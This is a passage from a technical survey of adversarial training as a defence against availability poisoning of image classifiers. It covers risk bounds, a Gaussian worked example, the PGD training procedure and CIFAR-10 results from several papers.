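Now let f* be the model with the lowest adversarial risk on D̂ among all the models F that the defender could train. Theorem 1 limits its clean risk to its own adversarial risk on D̂, which is no higher than that of any other model in F. Combining this with the inequality above gives

$$R(f^*,D)\;\le\;\min_{g\in F}R_{\text{adv}}(g,D;2\varepsilon)$$

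The perturbed distribution D̂ no longer appears on the right-hand side of the bound. Whatever the attacker does within budget, exact adversarial training produces a model whose clean risk is at most the best 2ε-adversarial risk achievable on clean data. Standard training has no such bound, even when it exactly minimises the ordinary loss on D̂.

The derivation also works for a larger defence budget r, with r + ε in place of 2ε, so an overcautious defender gets a higher bound on clean risk. If training stops while the adversarial risk is still τ above its minimum, the bound rises by τ.

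The lowest value the bound can take depends on how close together the classes are. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and we pair as many cat pictures as possible with dog pictures within 2r of them. The r-balls around two paired pictures overlap, and a classifier can't call a picture in the overlap both a cat and a dog, so it must make an adversarial error on at least one picture in each pair. If a fraction m of the pictures can be paired this way, the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach is m/2. Pydi and Jog take this formula from earlier work and extend it to classes of unequal size.

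For the ceiling at ε = 8/255, r is 16/255, so two pictures can be paired only if each of their 3,072 colour values differs by at most 32 levels. Photographs of different things are rarely that similar, so the ceiling could in principle be close to zero, but only if F contains every possible classifier. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 result that a strictly robust classifier may need capacity that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even when the classes are well separated. The ceiling may be much higher for the networks people can train.

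### Robustness at test time

Theorem 1 is about accuracy on clean inputs, but some defenders also face test-time attacks. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies "stability attacks", which perturb training data so that an adversarially trained model is not robust at test time. The paper proves that a defence budget of 2ε on the perturbed data is enough to ensure robustness to test-time perturbations of size ε.

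The triangle inequality proves this as well. Suppose that the test-time attacker moves a clean input x to x′, with Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε. In training, x would have appeared as some x̂ within ε of x, so x′ is within 2ε of x̂. The worst loss in the ε-ball around x is then at most the worst loss in the 2ε-ball around x̂, and averaging gives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f,D;\varepsilon)\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D;2\varepsilon)$$

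More generally, the adversarial risk on the perturbed data with a defence budget of s + ε is an upper bound on the risk on clean data under test-time perturbations of size s. Theorem 1 is the case s = 0.

The theorem bounds the test-time adversarial risk by the quantity the defender minimises, but that quantity may be large, so "ensure" is a strong word. By the same reasoning as for the ceiling, a model that minimises this quantity exactly has an ε-adversarial risk on clean data of at most the lowest achievable 3ε-adversarial risk.

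In the 2022 paper's experiments, a defence budget equal to the attack budget preserved the network's accuracy on clean images but not its robustness. Tao and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a defence budget of 8/255 and tested its robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of test-time attacks. After training on clean data, the network classified 82.17% of clean test images correctly and 46.99% under AutoAttack. When the training images were perturbed by up to 8/255 with a version of the "hypocritical" attack (P2), accuracy on clean test images rose to 88.07%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 35.44%.

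A defence budget of 2ε is always sufficient, but a smaller one is sometimes enough. In a Gaussian model whose non-robust features have size η, the 2022 paper shows that the optimal linear classifier stops relying on those features once the budget reaches ε + η, where η can be much smaller than ε. With any smaller budget, it still uses all of them. The best budget for real images has to be found by experiment.

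### What the theorem leaves open

The right-hand side of Theorem 1 can be large even when the bound is exact. A classifier that always answers "cat" gives the same answer throughout every ball, so its two sides are equal, but with ten equally common classes both are 90%. The bound can also be very loose. With no attack, D̂ equals D and Theorem 1 still holds, so the right-hand side is the adversarial risk on clean data. The ResNet-18 that Tao and colleagues trained on clean data got 17.83% of clean test images wrong, while its adversarial error at 8/255, which serves as the bound, was at least 53.01%.

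The theorem also does not imply that training will find the minimum. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training came close to the lowest achievable training loss. However, a defender who measures that loss with PGD may underestimate the true adversarial risk, because PGD can miss the worst point in a ball. The clean risk may then exceed the measured value. Certification methods avoid this problem by computing a guaranteed upper limit on the loss in each ball, but they usually give looser numbers.

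The bound also applies to a model from standard training, but such a model usually has a very high adversarial risk, so the bound allows its clean risk to be low or high. The theorem therefore does not prove that standard training fails, and comparing upper bounds cannot show which of two models has the lower risk. When an attack fails against a network, as random class-wide noise did against DenseNet-121, standard training may well give better clean accuracy than adversarial training.

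### From distributions to training sets

A real defender has a finite training set and no access to D̂ as a distribution. Fortunately, the one-point argument works on a dataset directly. Let S be the clean sample of n examples and let x̂ᵢ be the perturbed version of the i-th input. For every model f and every r ≥ ε,

$$R(f,D)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\Delta(\hat x_i,x')\le r}\ell(f(x'),y_i)\;+\;\big[R(f,D)-R(f,S)\big]$$

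The first term on the right is the adversarial loss on the defender's training set. It is at least R(f, S), the average loss on the clean sample, because the inequality holds for each example. This step uses no probability, so it holds for every dataset and every model, including a model the defender chose after seeing the perturbed data. It also matches the game more closely than Theorem 1 does, since the attacker perturbs a finite sample, and the perturbed sample may not come from any natural distribution D̂.

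The term in brackets is the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between a model's risk on new data and its average loss on the clean sample. Any learner faces this gap, even without an attacker. The bound doesn't depend on the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between adversarial risk on new data and adversarial loss on the training set, and is usually larger.

The classical way to bound the ordinary gap is to find a limit that holds for every model the learner could have chosen, but this gives no useful bound for deep networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A network of that size can memorise its training set even when the labels are random, in which case it has no training error but does no better than guessing on new data. A limit that covers all such networks is too high to guarantee anything about the one the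 defender trained.

Some bounds avoid the worst case by considering how much the trained model depends on any one example. An attacker who sees the whole dataset complicates this approach, because they can recompute every perturbation when a single clean picture changes. The defender's training data might then change completely, even if the training method is very stable.

Held-out data offer a more practical guarantee. Suppose the defender sets aside 10,000 perturbed examples, trains on the rest and then computes an upper limit on the model's adversarial error on the held-out set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the clean error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most that limit plus 1.2 percentage points. This holds for a network of any size, but it requires that the attacker did not use the held-out examples when perturbing the training examples, which the defender usually can't check. It also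 requires a true upper limit on the loss in each ball, which PGD does not provide.

### What stability analysis adds

Wang and colleagues try to bound the robust generalisation gap for the models that adversarial training actually finds. They imagine replacing one training example with a new one and training again, then compare the two models' losses on the new example, which only one of them was trained on. If the expected difference is small whichever example they replace, training is "on-average stable", and the expected generalisation gap is no larger than that difference.

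Their simplest result assumes that the adversarial loss is a convex function of the network's weights. For T training steps of size α in a single pass through the data, the bound has the form

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;2rL_z\,\alpha L T+\frac{C}{n}$$

L bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z bounds how fast the loss's gradient changes with the input. C depends on the length of training, the noise in the gradients and how far the initial adversarial risk is from the best achievable. Unlike earlier stability bounds for adversarial training, this one depends on the data distribution, through C, so it can change when an attacker replaces D with D̂.

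The formula suggests why adversarial training generalises less well than standard training (r = 0). The gap can grow with the defence budget, and a large L_z magnifies the effect. Wang and colleagues found the same trend when they trained ResNet-18 on four image datasets with budgets from 0 to 8/255. Even a budget of 2/255 produced a large gap. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they also observed robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack starts to drop while training error is still falling.

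However, the bound is a weak numerical guarantee, because its first term is not divided by n and so does not shrink with more data. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for non-convex losses, a setting closer to deep networks. They state that this bound shrinks as n grows, but that requires the budget term to be negligible. For any fixed positive budget, their formula for a full pass through the data does not tend to zero.

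Their experiments also show that a small robust generalisation gap on perturbed data is not evidence that the data are safe. They perturbed both the training and test sets by up to 8/255 and trained with a defence budget of 4/255, which is too small for Theorem 1 to apply. Several effective attacks narrowed the gap. On CIFAR-100, stronger versions of the hypocritical attack narrowed it further and lowered robust test accuracy.

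The theory also makes assumptions that may not hold in practice. It requires the loss to be smooth, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, including the ResNet-18 in the experiments. Wang and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also treat the attack as a fixed rule that perturbs each example separately. The analysis does not cover an attacker who plans the perturbations for the whole dataset together, although the pointwise bound still holds in that case.

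## A worked example with Gaussian data

Nobody can compute the exact clean or adversarial risk of a network trained on photographs, so it is hard to tell how loose the bound is in practice. Tao and colleagues also study a two-class model simple enough to have formulas for both risks. They adapted it from one Tsipras and colleagues used to study test-time attacks.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has d + 1 independent features with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

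$$x_1\sim N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim N(\eta y,\sigma^2)$$

The feature x₁ is robust because its mean is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a small perturbation cannot reverse the sign. The other d features are weak and serve as the non-robust features. The attacker may move every feature by up to ε = 2η (an ℓ∞ budget), which is just enough to turn a mean of η into −η. Tao and colleagues assume that η is at most 1/3, so the attacker cannot make a weak feature more informative than the robust one.

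This example uses σ = 1 and η = 0.01, as in the paper's illustration, so ε = 0.02, and it sets d = 10,000. The attacker can move each feature by at most a fiftieth of the standard deviation of its noise. One weak feature predicts the label correctly 50.4% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Together, all 10,000 weak features reach 84.1%, the same as the robust feature on its own, because 10,000 × 0.01² = 1.

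### Standard training

The best classifier for this model is linear. It computes a weighted sum w·x and answers with the sign. If the two classes have means m and −m, the quantity y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·m and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot m}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction is largest when w points in the same direction as m. Standard training with unlimited data therefore gives each feature a weight equal to its mean in the training data (up to a common scale, which doesn't affect the sign).

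On clean data the weights are 1 for the robust feature and 0.01 for each weak one. The fraction is then √2, about 1.414, and the accuracy is 92.1%.

Now suppose the attacker subtracts 0.02y from every weak feature. Each weak mean becomes −0.01, and standard training gives each weak feature a weight of −0.01. When this classifier meets clean data, the robust feature adds 1 to the average score and the weak features subtract 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is also 1. The average score is zero and the accuracy is 50.0%. (That it comes out at exactly 50% is a result of choosing d = 10,000. With 40,000 weak features, the same attack would bring accuracy down to 9.0%.)

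The attacker could instead strengthen the weak features by adding 0.02y to each, which raises their means to 0.03. Standard training then gives them three times their optimal weight. On clean data the average score is 1 + 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 4, with a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16. The ratio of the two falls to 1.265 and the accuracy to 89.7%. The weak features still point to the correct class, so the classifier loses accuracy only because it gives their noise too much weight.

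Write D̂₁ for the reversed distribution, D̂₂ for the strengthened one, and f with a subscript for the best classifier on each. Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper puts the three clean risks in order for any η > 0:

$$R(f_D,D)\;<\;R(f_{\hat D_2},D)\;<\;R(f_{\hat D_1},D)$$

In the example these are 7.9%, 10.3% and 50.0%. The theorem can be proved by setting t = dη². With σ = 1, the fractions inside Φ are √(1+t) for the clean classifier, (1+3t)/√(1+9t) after strengthening and (1−t)/√(1+t) after reversal. Squaring and cross-multiplying leaves a positive difference for each inequality, 4t for the left-hand one and, when t is below 1, 32t² for the right-hand one. When t is 1 or more, the right-hand inequality still holds because the fraction after reversal is zero or negative, while the one after strengthening is positive.

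After strengthening, accuracy is lowest, at 82.7%, when d is about 1,100. Ignoring the weak features altogether would give 84.1%. With many more weak features, accuracy rises again because even badly weighted evidence is enough to classify well.

### Adversarial training

Suppose the defender trains with budget r. The worst perturbation moves every feature by r in whichever direction lowers the score for the correct label, and so reduces that score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. The accuracy under attack is

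$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot m-r\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Each feature's mean is now worth r less than it was. As long as some mean exceeds r in size, the best weights are

$$w_i=\operatorname{sign}(m_i)\,\max(|m_i|-r,\,0)$$

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. It moves each mean towards zero by r, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than r. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derive it in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* as the optimal linear rule against ℓ∞ perturbations. Tao and colleagues get the same weights by treating the two attacks separately, but soft-thresholding covers both with one formula.

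After reversal, each weak mean is −0.01, which is smaller in size than the budget of 0.02, so the weak features get no weight. The classifier relies on the robust feature alone, and its clean accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%. The defender loses the useful information in the weak features but is no longer misled by them. Adding more weak features doesn't change this accuracy, whereas accuracy under standard training falls steadily.

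After strengthening, each weak mean is 0.03. The defence subtracts 0.02, exactly what the attack added, which restores the clean value of 0.01. It also subtracts 0.02 from the robust feature, which the attacker had left alone, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0.01. This lowers the fraction inside Φ only from 1.41421 to 1.41414, so the accuracy is still 92.1%, with about one more mistake per 100,000 inputs than the clean optimum.

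By Theorem 3, adversarial training gives a lower clean risk than standard training on both perturbed distributions for any η between 0 and 1/3. In the example, it lowers the risk from 50.0% to 15.9% after reversal and from 10.3% to 7.9% after strengthening. The limit of 1/3 comes from the strengthened case. At η = 1/3, the strengthened weak features have a mean of 1, the same as the robust feature. Subtracting the budget from every feature's mean then leaves their proportions unchanged, so adversarial training produces the same classifier as standard training. Below 1/3, the subtraction takes proportionally more from the weak features, which corrects their excess weight.

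The theorem does not cover unperturbed training data, on which adversarial training lowers accuracy from 92.1% to 84.1%. The clean weak means of 0.01 are also below the budget, so the defender discards the weak features. This defender is therefore more accurate when an attack strengthens those features than when there is no attack. A similar effect may explain why "hypocritical" perturbations raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues attribute that rise to greater reliance on non-robust features, which predict well but are brittle.

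The classifier trained on strengthened data is also brittle in the model. If a test-time attacker can move each feature by 0.02, this classifier misclassifies 51.1% of inputs, compared with 16.4% for the classifier that uses only the robust feature. In the 2022 version of the model, the attacker strengthens the robust feature as well. Adversarial training then produces exactly the clean-data classifier, including its weaknesses at test time.

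Other attacks that shift the class means can be handled in the same way. Within the attack budget, a weak mean can end up anywhere between −0.01 and 0.03, and soft-thresholding turns that range into weights between 0 and 0.01. No weak feature can therefore get a weight with the wrong sign or one larger than its clean mean. A little algebra then shows that clean accuracy stays at 84.1% or above for any mixture of shifts that are equal and opposite for the two classes. If the defender trains adversarially with the right budget, no attack of this kind does more harm than reversing all the weak features.

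### Checking the bound

The table gives the results for all six combinations of data and training. The adversarial risk is calculated with a defence budget of 0.02. By Theorem 1, the clean risk in the last column can't exceed the adversarial risk next to it.

| Training data | Training | Weights (robust; each weak) | Error on training data | Adversarial risk on training data | Clean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
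| Clean | Standard | 1; 0.01 | 7.9% | 50.6% | 7.9% |
| Reversed | Standard | 1; −0.01 | 7.9% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Strengthened | Standard | 1; 0.03 | 0.1% | 10.4% | 10.3% |
| Clean | Adversarial | 1; 0 | 15.9% | 16.4% | 15.9% |
| Reversed | Adversarial | 1; 0 | 15.9% | 16.4% | 15.9% |
| Strengthened | Adversarial | 0.98; 0.01 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier from standard training on reversed data seems accurate if one checks only its ordinary error, which is 7.9% on data like its training data. Its adversarial risk of 50.6% shows that it could do much worse on clean inputs, and it does misclassify half of them.

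The bound is so close because the search for the worst perturbation almost reconstructs the clean data. The classifier has negative weights on the weak features, so the most damaging change is to add 0.02y to each of them, which undoes the attack. The search also lowers the robust feature's mean from 1 to 0.98, which accounts for the remaining 0.6 points. The gap on strengthened data also comes entirely from the robust feature.

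But a high adversarial risk does not prove an attack. The classifier in the first row of the table has the same 7.9% and 50.6% as the one in the second, and it is the best possible classifier for clean data. Flipping the signs of all the weak features turns one training set into the other, so the defender cannot tell from the data which situation they are in. If the true weak means might be either 0.01 or −0.01, a classifier that uses the weak features risks 50% error to gain eight percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training gives up that gain and gets 15.9% error in both cases.

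The adversarially trained classifiers also have bounds low enough to be useful. After reversal, the clean risk is 15.9% and the bound is 16.4%. After strengthening, the clean risk is 7.9% and the bound is 8.1%. A defender who knew the budget could calculate both bounds without seeing a clean example.

The lowest 2ε-adversarial risk achievable on clean data is a ceiling that holds for every attack within budget. With a budget of 0.04, soft-thresholding removes the weak features and leaves 0.96 of the robust one, so the ceiling is Φ(−0.96), or 16.9%. An attacker can raise the defender's bound to this ceiling by moving every feature, including the robust one, by 0.02 against the label. The robust mean in the training data falls to 0.98, the defence subtracts another 0.02, and the adversarial risk is 16.9%. The trained classifier still uses only the robust feature, however, so its clean risk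 remains 15.9%. The ceiling is one percentage point higher than the worst result found above because it allows for attacks that do more than shift the means.

### Limits of the model

Tao and colleagues prove Theorem 3 only for linear classifiers and describe the non-linear case as highly nontrivial, but Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal had already dealt with that case for data of this kind. Their *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that when the two classes are Gaussian with opposite means and the same covariance, no classifier has a lower adversarial risk than the best linear one. The result covers both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers, so restricting the theorem to linear classifiers loses no generality for the two attacks in the example. The restriction might matter against an attacker who perturbs each input differently, because the perturbed data may no longer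 be Gaussian. The example also differs from practice, since photographs are not Gaussian and deep networks are far from linear.

The example also assumes that the defender knows the attack budget. After reversal, a defence budget of 0.01 is enough to remove the weak features, and a larger one does no further harm until it reaches 1. But with a budget of 0.005, the weak features keep half their misleading weight and clean accuracy is only 67.2%. After strengthening, overestimating the budget lowers accuracy. A defence budget of 0.03 removes the weak features entirely, and accuracy falls from 92.1% to 84.1%. A budget of about 0.0202 does at least as well as any other against either attack, and 0.02 is almost exactly as good.

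Knowing the right distance measure matters just as much. If the defender limits perturbations by their ℓ2 length instead, all weight vectors of the same length lose the same amount under attack, so adversarial training does not favour the robust feature. Dobriban and colleagues show that with equally common classes, the best classifier without an attack is then also the most robust one. A more general result in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) implies that this classifier is the only optimal linear rule when every feature has equal noise and the budget is smaller than the length of the class mean.

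On the reversed data, that rule is the misled classifier, which gets 50% of clean inputs wrong. The class mean has ℓ2 length 1.41, whereas moving each of the 10,000 features by 0.02 is a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget below 1.41 therefore returns the misled classifier. Theorem 1 would require a budget of 2, at which no classifier can get its adversarial risk below 50%, so the bound still holds but is useless. The ℓ∞ defence works because it penalises each of the 10,000 small weights separately.

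The example also assumes unlimited data, but a finite sample gives only estimates of the means. Suppose the defender has 10,000 examples, multiplies each input by its label, averages the results and soft-thresholds the averages. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the weak means. After reversal, about 16% of the weak features will have an estimated mean below −0.02 by chance, and these keep negative weights after thresholding. Clean accuracy is then about 81.1% instead of 84.1%. Averaging without thresholding gives about 87.6% on clean data, so having fewer examples also lowers the accuracy of standard training.

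Perhaps the biggest difference from real networks is that the model's standard learner weighs all the evidence correctly for the data it is given. Strengthening the weak features lowers its accuracy by only 2.4 points, whereas the corresponding attack (P2) lowered the accuracy of Tao and colleagues' ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by about 33 points. The contrast is larger for random noise. If the attacker strengthens a random half of the weak features and reverses the rest, standard training in the model still reaches 79.3% and adversarial training 89.0%, but class-wide random noise left the real network at chance. The Gaussian learner keeps using the robust feature however easy the weak ones become, whereas a network trained by gradient descent may hardly learn it at all.

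## Adversarial training on perturbed data, step by step

In the Gaussian example, a formula gives the best weights against every perturbation within the budget. Deep networks have no such formula, so the defender has to search for a damaging perturbation of each image and search again as the weights change. In their 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues did this as follows, with a defence budget r equal to the attack budget:

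1. Take a batch of 128 images as received, with their labels, and apply the usual random cropping and mirroring.
2. Pick a random starting point within r of each image.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each colour value and move the value by r/5 in the direction that raises the loss. Clip any value that is now more than r from the received image or outside the valid range. Do this seven times.
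4. Update the network's weights on the resulting images, using the original labels.
5. Continue for up to 150 epochs, checking the network on a held-out set to decide when to stop.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, each search step is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\tfrac{r}{5}\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big)$$

where Π does the clipping. Under the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length r/5.

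With a budget of 8/255, each step moves a colour value by 1.6 levels, so seven steps can move it by 11.2. That is enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge, but not from one edge to the other, which is 16 levels away. The search can therefore miss the point with the highest loss. But it only has to find a point where the loss is at least as high as on the clean picture, not the clean picture itself.

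The argument behind Theorem 1 still holds when the defender crops or mirrors the pictures. Cropping and mirroring only move or remove colour values, so the clean picture, cropped or mirrored in the same way, would still be within r of the defender's perturbed one.

The defender can't save computing time by perturbing every image once and reusing the results. P1 data already consist of adversarial examples with correct labels, and standard training on them fails. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that a network trained on fixed perturbations only has to fit those particular images, whereas adversarial training keeps searching for new perturbations that fool the current network, until the network classifies every point in the ball correctly. With seven search steps, each update needs about eight times as much computation as in standard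 training.

### When to stop

Tao and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 examples "from the training set" for early stopping. They do not say whether the attacker had perturbed these examples. If the examples were clean, the defender in the experiment had data that a real defender may lack.

Standard training on P3 data gave 9.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an untrained network gets about 10% by guessing. A defender who kept the epoch that did best on clean examples would be unlikely to end up with a result that low. This suggests that the examples used for early stopping were not clean, or that the standard-training runs did not use early stopping.

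A defender without clean data should not rely on ordinary accuracy on perturbed held-out examples, because a network that has learned the perturbations will score well. The adversarial loss on those examples is a better guide because, by the one-point argument, it is at least as high as the loss on the clean versions of the same pictures, however the attacker planned the perturbations. It is still imperfect, because the epoch with the lowest PGD estimate of the adversarial loss may not have the best clean accuracy.

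It may be worth taking and labelling some new photographs. With 1,000 clean test images, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. For a single class with 100 images, the margin is about seven points, which is small enough to detect an attack that has ruined the class.

### The 2021 results

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both attacker and defender. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images. "2019" refers to the attack by Feng and colleagues.

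| Attack | Standard training | Random noise | PGD adversarial training | GAIRAT | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 81.90 | 87.43 |
| 2019 | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 79.96 | 85.51 |
| P1 | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 79.61 | 86.05 |
| P2 | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 82.68 | 88.98 |
| P3 | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 82.05 | 84.39 |
| P4 | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 82.81 | 84.22 |
| P5 | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 82.28 | 87.78 |

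Under attack, the accuracy of standard training falls from 94.62% to between 9.40% and 61.35%. PGD adversarial training stays between 82.84% and 86.74%, within about two and a half points of its accuracy with clean training data. Most of the remaining drop in accuracy is the usual effect of adversarial training, which lowers accuracy by more than nine points even without an attack.

GAIRAT and FAT are variants of adversarial training. GAIRAT gives more weight to images close to the boundary between classes, and it did worse than the plain method under all six attacks. FAT ends each search soon after the network misclassifies the image, instead of looking for the worst point. It did better than the plain method under five of the six attacks. Tao and colleagues suggest this may be because FAT is designed to give a tight bound on adversarial risk. But FAT also led the plain method by 2.25 points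 on clean data, more than its average lead of 1.5 points under attack, so it may reduce accuracy less in general.

The random-noise column is a control in which the learner adds uniform noise from the same ball to each image, without searching for a damaging direction. Under five of the attacks, this raised accuracy by at most about two points. The defence's success therefore depends on the search for a damaging direction.

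The cat detector described earlier shows why random noise works less well than a search. Random noise of up to 8 levels mostly cancels when the detector adds it up, and typically changes the total by about 1% of what the attacker's pattern contributes. A search can find the right sign in every place and remove the whole contribution. Random noise helped more against P5, raising accuracy from 10.12% to 27.56%, still 57 points below PGD adversarial training.

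Each number comes from a single run. The test set has 10,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 0.7 points at this level of accuracy, before counting differences between training runs. The table is therefore weak evidence about which attack is worst for an adversarially trained network, but chance cannot explain gains of around 70 points.

The defence also worked for other networks. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Tao and colleagues trained VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on data perturbed by each of the five attacks P1 to P5. Adversarial training reached between 86.5% and 92.0% accuracy in all twenty cases. It lowered accuracy in one case, where random class-wide noise had failed against DenseNet-121. That network reached 93.4% with standard training and 88.3% with adversarial training.

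### Other datasets and tasks

Tao and colleagues also tested a two-class subset of ImageNet with 2,600 training photographs of jellyfish and bulbuls, a kind of songbird. The budget was 0.1, or about 25 levels, three times the usual limit. Depending on the attack, ResNet-18's accuracy was between 48% and 84% with standard training and between 84% and 93% with adversarial training. Standard training on clean photographs gave 96%. The test set has only 100 photographs, so the margin of error is around six points. The largest improvement, from 48% to 84%, is clear, but the smallest, from 84% to 90%, could be chance.

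The attacks also work in rotation-based self-supervised learning, which does not use human labels. The network first learns to tell whether a picture is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A simple classifier then learns to recognise objects from the network's features, using clean labelled pictures. When Tao and colleagues perturbed the pictures for the rotation task, accuracy at recognising objects fell from 64.5% to between 14.0% and 49.8%. Adversarial training on the rotation task raised it to between 66.0% and 67.4%, slightly above standard training on clean pictures. This fits earlier suggestions that the features of robust networks transfer better to new tasks. Tao and colleagues do not report results for adversarial training on clean pictures, so the effect of the perturbations themselves is unclear.

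Tao and colleagues used images of digits stacked on photographs to test how the choice of ball affects the defence. Shah and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on these images, allowing every colour value to change by up to 0.3, which is too small a change to turn a zero into a one. The networks still relied only on the digits. Tao and colleagues instead allowed unlimited changes to the digit half and none to the photograph. With the digits randomised, accuracy was between 88.6% and 91.2%, compared with about 50% in the earlier attempt. But this defender knew exactly where the misleading pattern was, which a real defender would not.

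### Replications

Fowl and colleagues tested adversarial training against their own attack, which reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 7%. Adversarial training raised it to 83.01%, averaged over five runs. Training with random noise gave 6.55%, which supports the control result from 2021. Five other defences, including smoothing the images and mixing pairs of them, each gave less than 25%. Fowl and colleagues wanted their attack to keep people from learning from released data, and they list the success of adversarial training among the attack's limitations, so they had little reason to exaggerate that success.

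*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is a broader benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common settings. The table compares its results for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with the other results, and includes the full clean-accuracy column from the 2022 paper on stability attacks. All the attacks use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One of them, NTGA, approximates the defender's network with a simpler statistical model.

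| Attack | Tao and colleagues, 2021 | Tao and colleagues, 2022 | Fowl and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.18 | 82.17 | – | – |
| 2019 attack | 82.84 | 81.25 | – | 76.85 |
| Error-minimising noise | – | 83.67 | – | 82.51 |
| NTGA | – | 82.99 | – | 69.70 |
| Adversarial (P1 or stronger) | 84.18 | 77.35 | 83.01 | 79.92 |
| Hypocritical (P2 or stronger) | 86.74 | 88.07 | – | 81.49 |

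Adversarial training prevents a collapse in accuracy in every case, but the accuracy it reaches varies between papers. Accuracy under NTGA differs by 13 points between two papers that used the same network, dataset and attack budget. Even without an attack, accuracy differs by three points between the two papers by Tao and colleagues. Training details matter, so a defender should compare a result with a clean-data baseline from the same training setup, not with a number from another paper.

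Qin and colleagues also tested attacks that are not in the table. Adversarial training reached 77.46% accuracy on robust error-minimising noise and just over 81% on two attacks with ℓ2 budgets. Against an attack that changes a single pixel in each image, it reached only 14.95%, no better than standard training. That attack can change the pixel by far more than 8 levels, so the perturbed image is outside the ℓ∞ budget and Theorem 1 does not apply.

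### Why perturbed data can give better results

P2 is the only attack in the 2021 table for which PGD adversarial training, GAIRAT and FAT all did better on the perturbed data than on clean data. The gains were only 0.8 to 1.6 points. The 2022 experiments by Tao and colleagues show the effect more clearly and on more datasets. The table gives clean accuracy after adversarial training with a budget of 8/255.

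| Dataset | No attack | Adversarial perturbations | Hypocritical perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 77.35 | 88.07 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95 | 87.50 | 96.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 52.14 | 62.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 49.52 | 55.92 |

Hypocritical perturbations raised accuracy on all four datasets. They also raised it for five other architectures on CIFAR-10, by between 3.3 and 10.1 points.

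The likely explanation is that, as in the Gaussian model, strengthened weak features survive adversarial training and still help on clean inputs. Perturbations towards a wrong class don't help in this way, and they lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets.

If this is right, the networks should also be easier to fool at test time, as the CIFAR-10 network was. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 24.30% to 18.74% on CIFAR-100 and from 50.50% to 35.43% on SVHN.

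The effect may have been larger in 2022 because the attacker computed the perturbations differently. In 2021 Tao and colleagues used a classifier from standard training, which relies on features that even a tiny perturbation can reverse. In 2022 they used a classifier adversarially trained at a small budget, 2/255. Its features are somewhat harder to reverse, so they should be more likely to survive the defender's training once the attacker has strengthened them.

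### Adding clean data

A defender who has some clean data can add it to the perturbed set. Tao and colleagues tried this on SVHN, which comes with 531,131 extra training images. Adding more clean images improved accuracy under both standard and adversarial training, and they recommend combining clean data with adversarial training.

Other experiments suggest that a modest amount of clean data could make adversarial training unnecessary. Fowl and colleagues trained a network in the standard way on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images clean and the rest perturbed. It reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 83.01% from adversarial training on fully perturbed data. Training on the clean images alone gave 82.30%, but Liu and colleagues got about 14 points less from the same number of clean images, so this comparison also depends on the training details. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised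 and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), standard training reached between 75.6% and 84.2% with 5% of the images clean.

Attackers can also design for partly clean training sets. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents such an attack and reports that adding 20% clean data does not defeat it. A defender with a few thousand trusted images could train both ways and compare the networks on held-out clean images.

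### Larger datasets and newer defences

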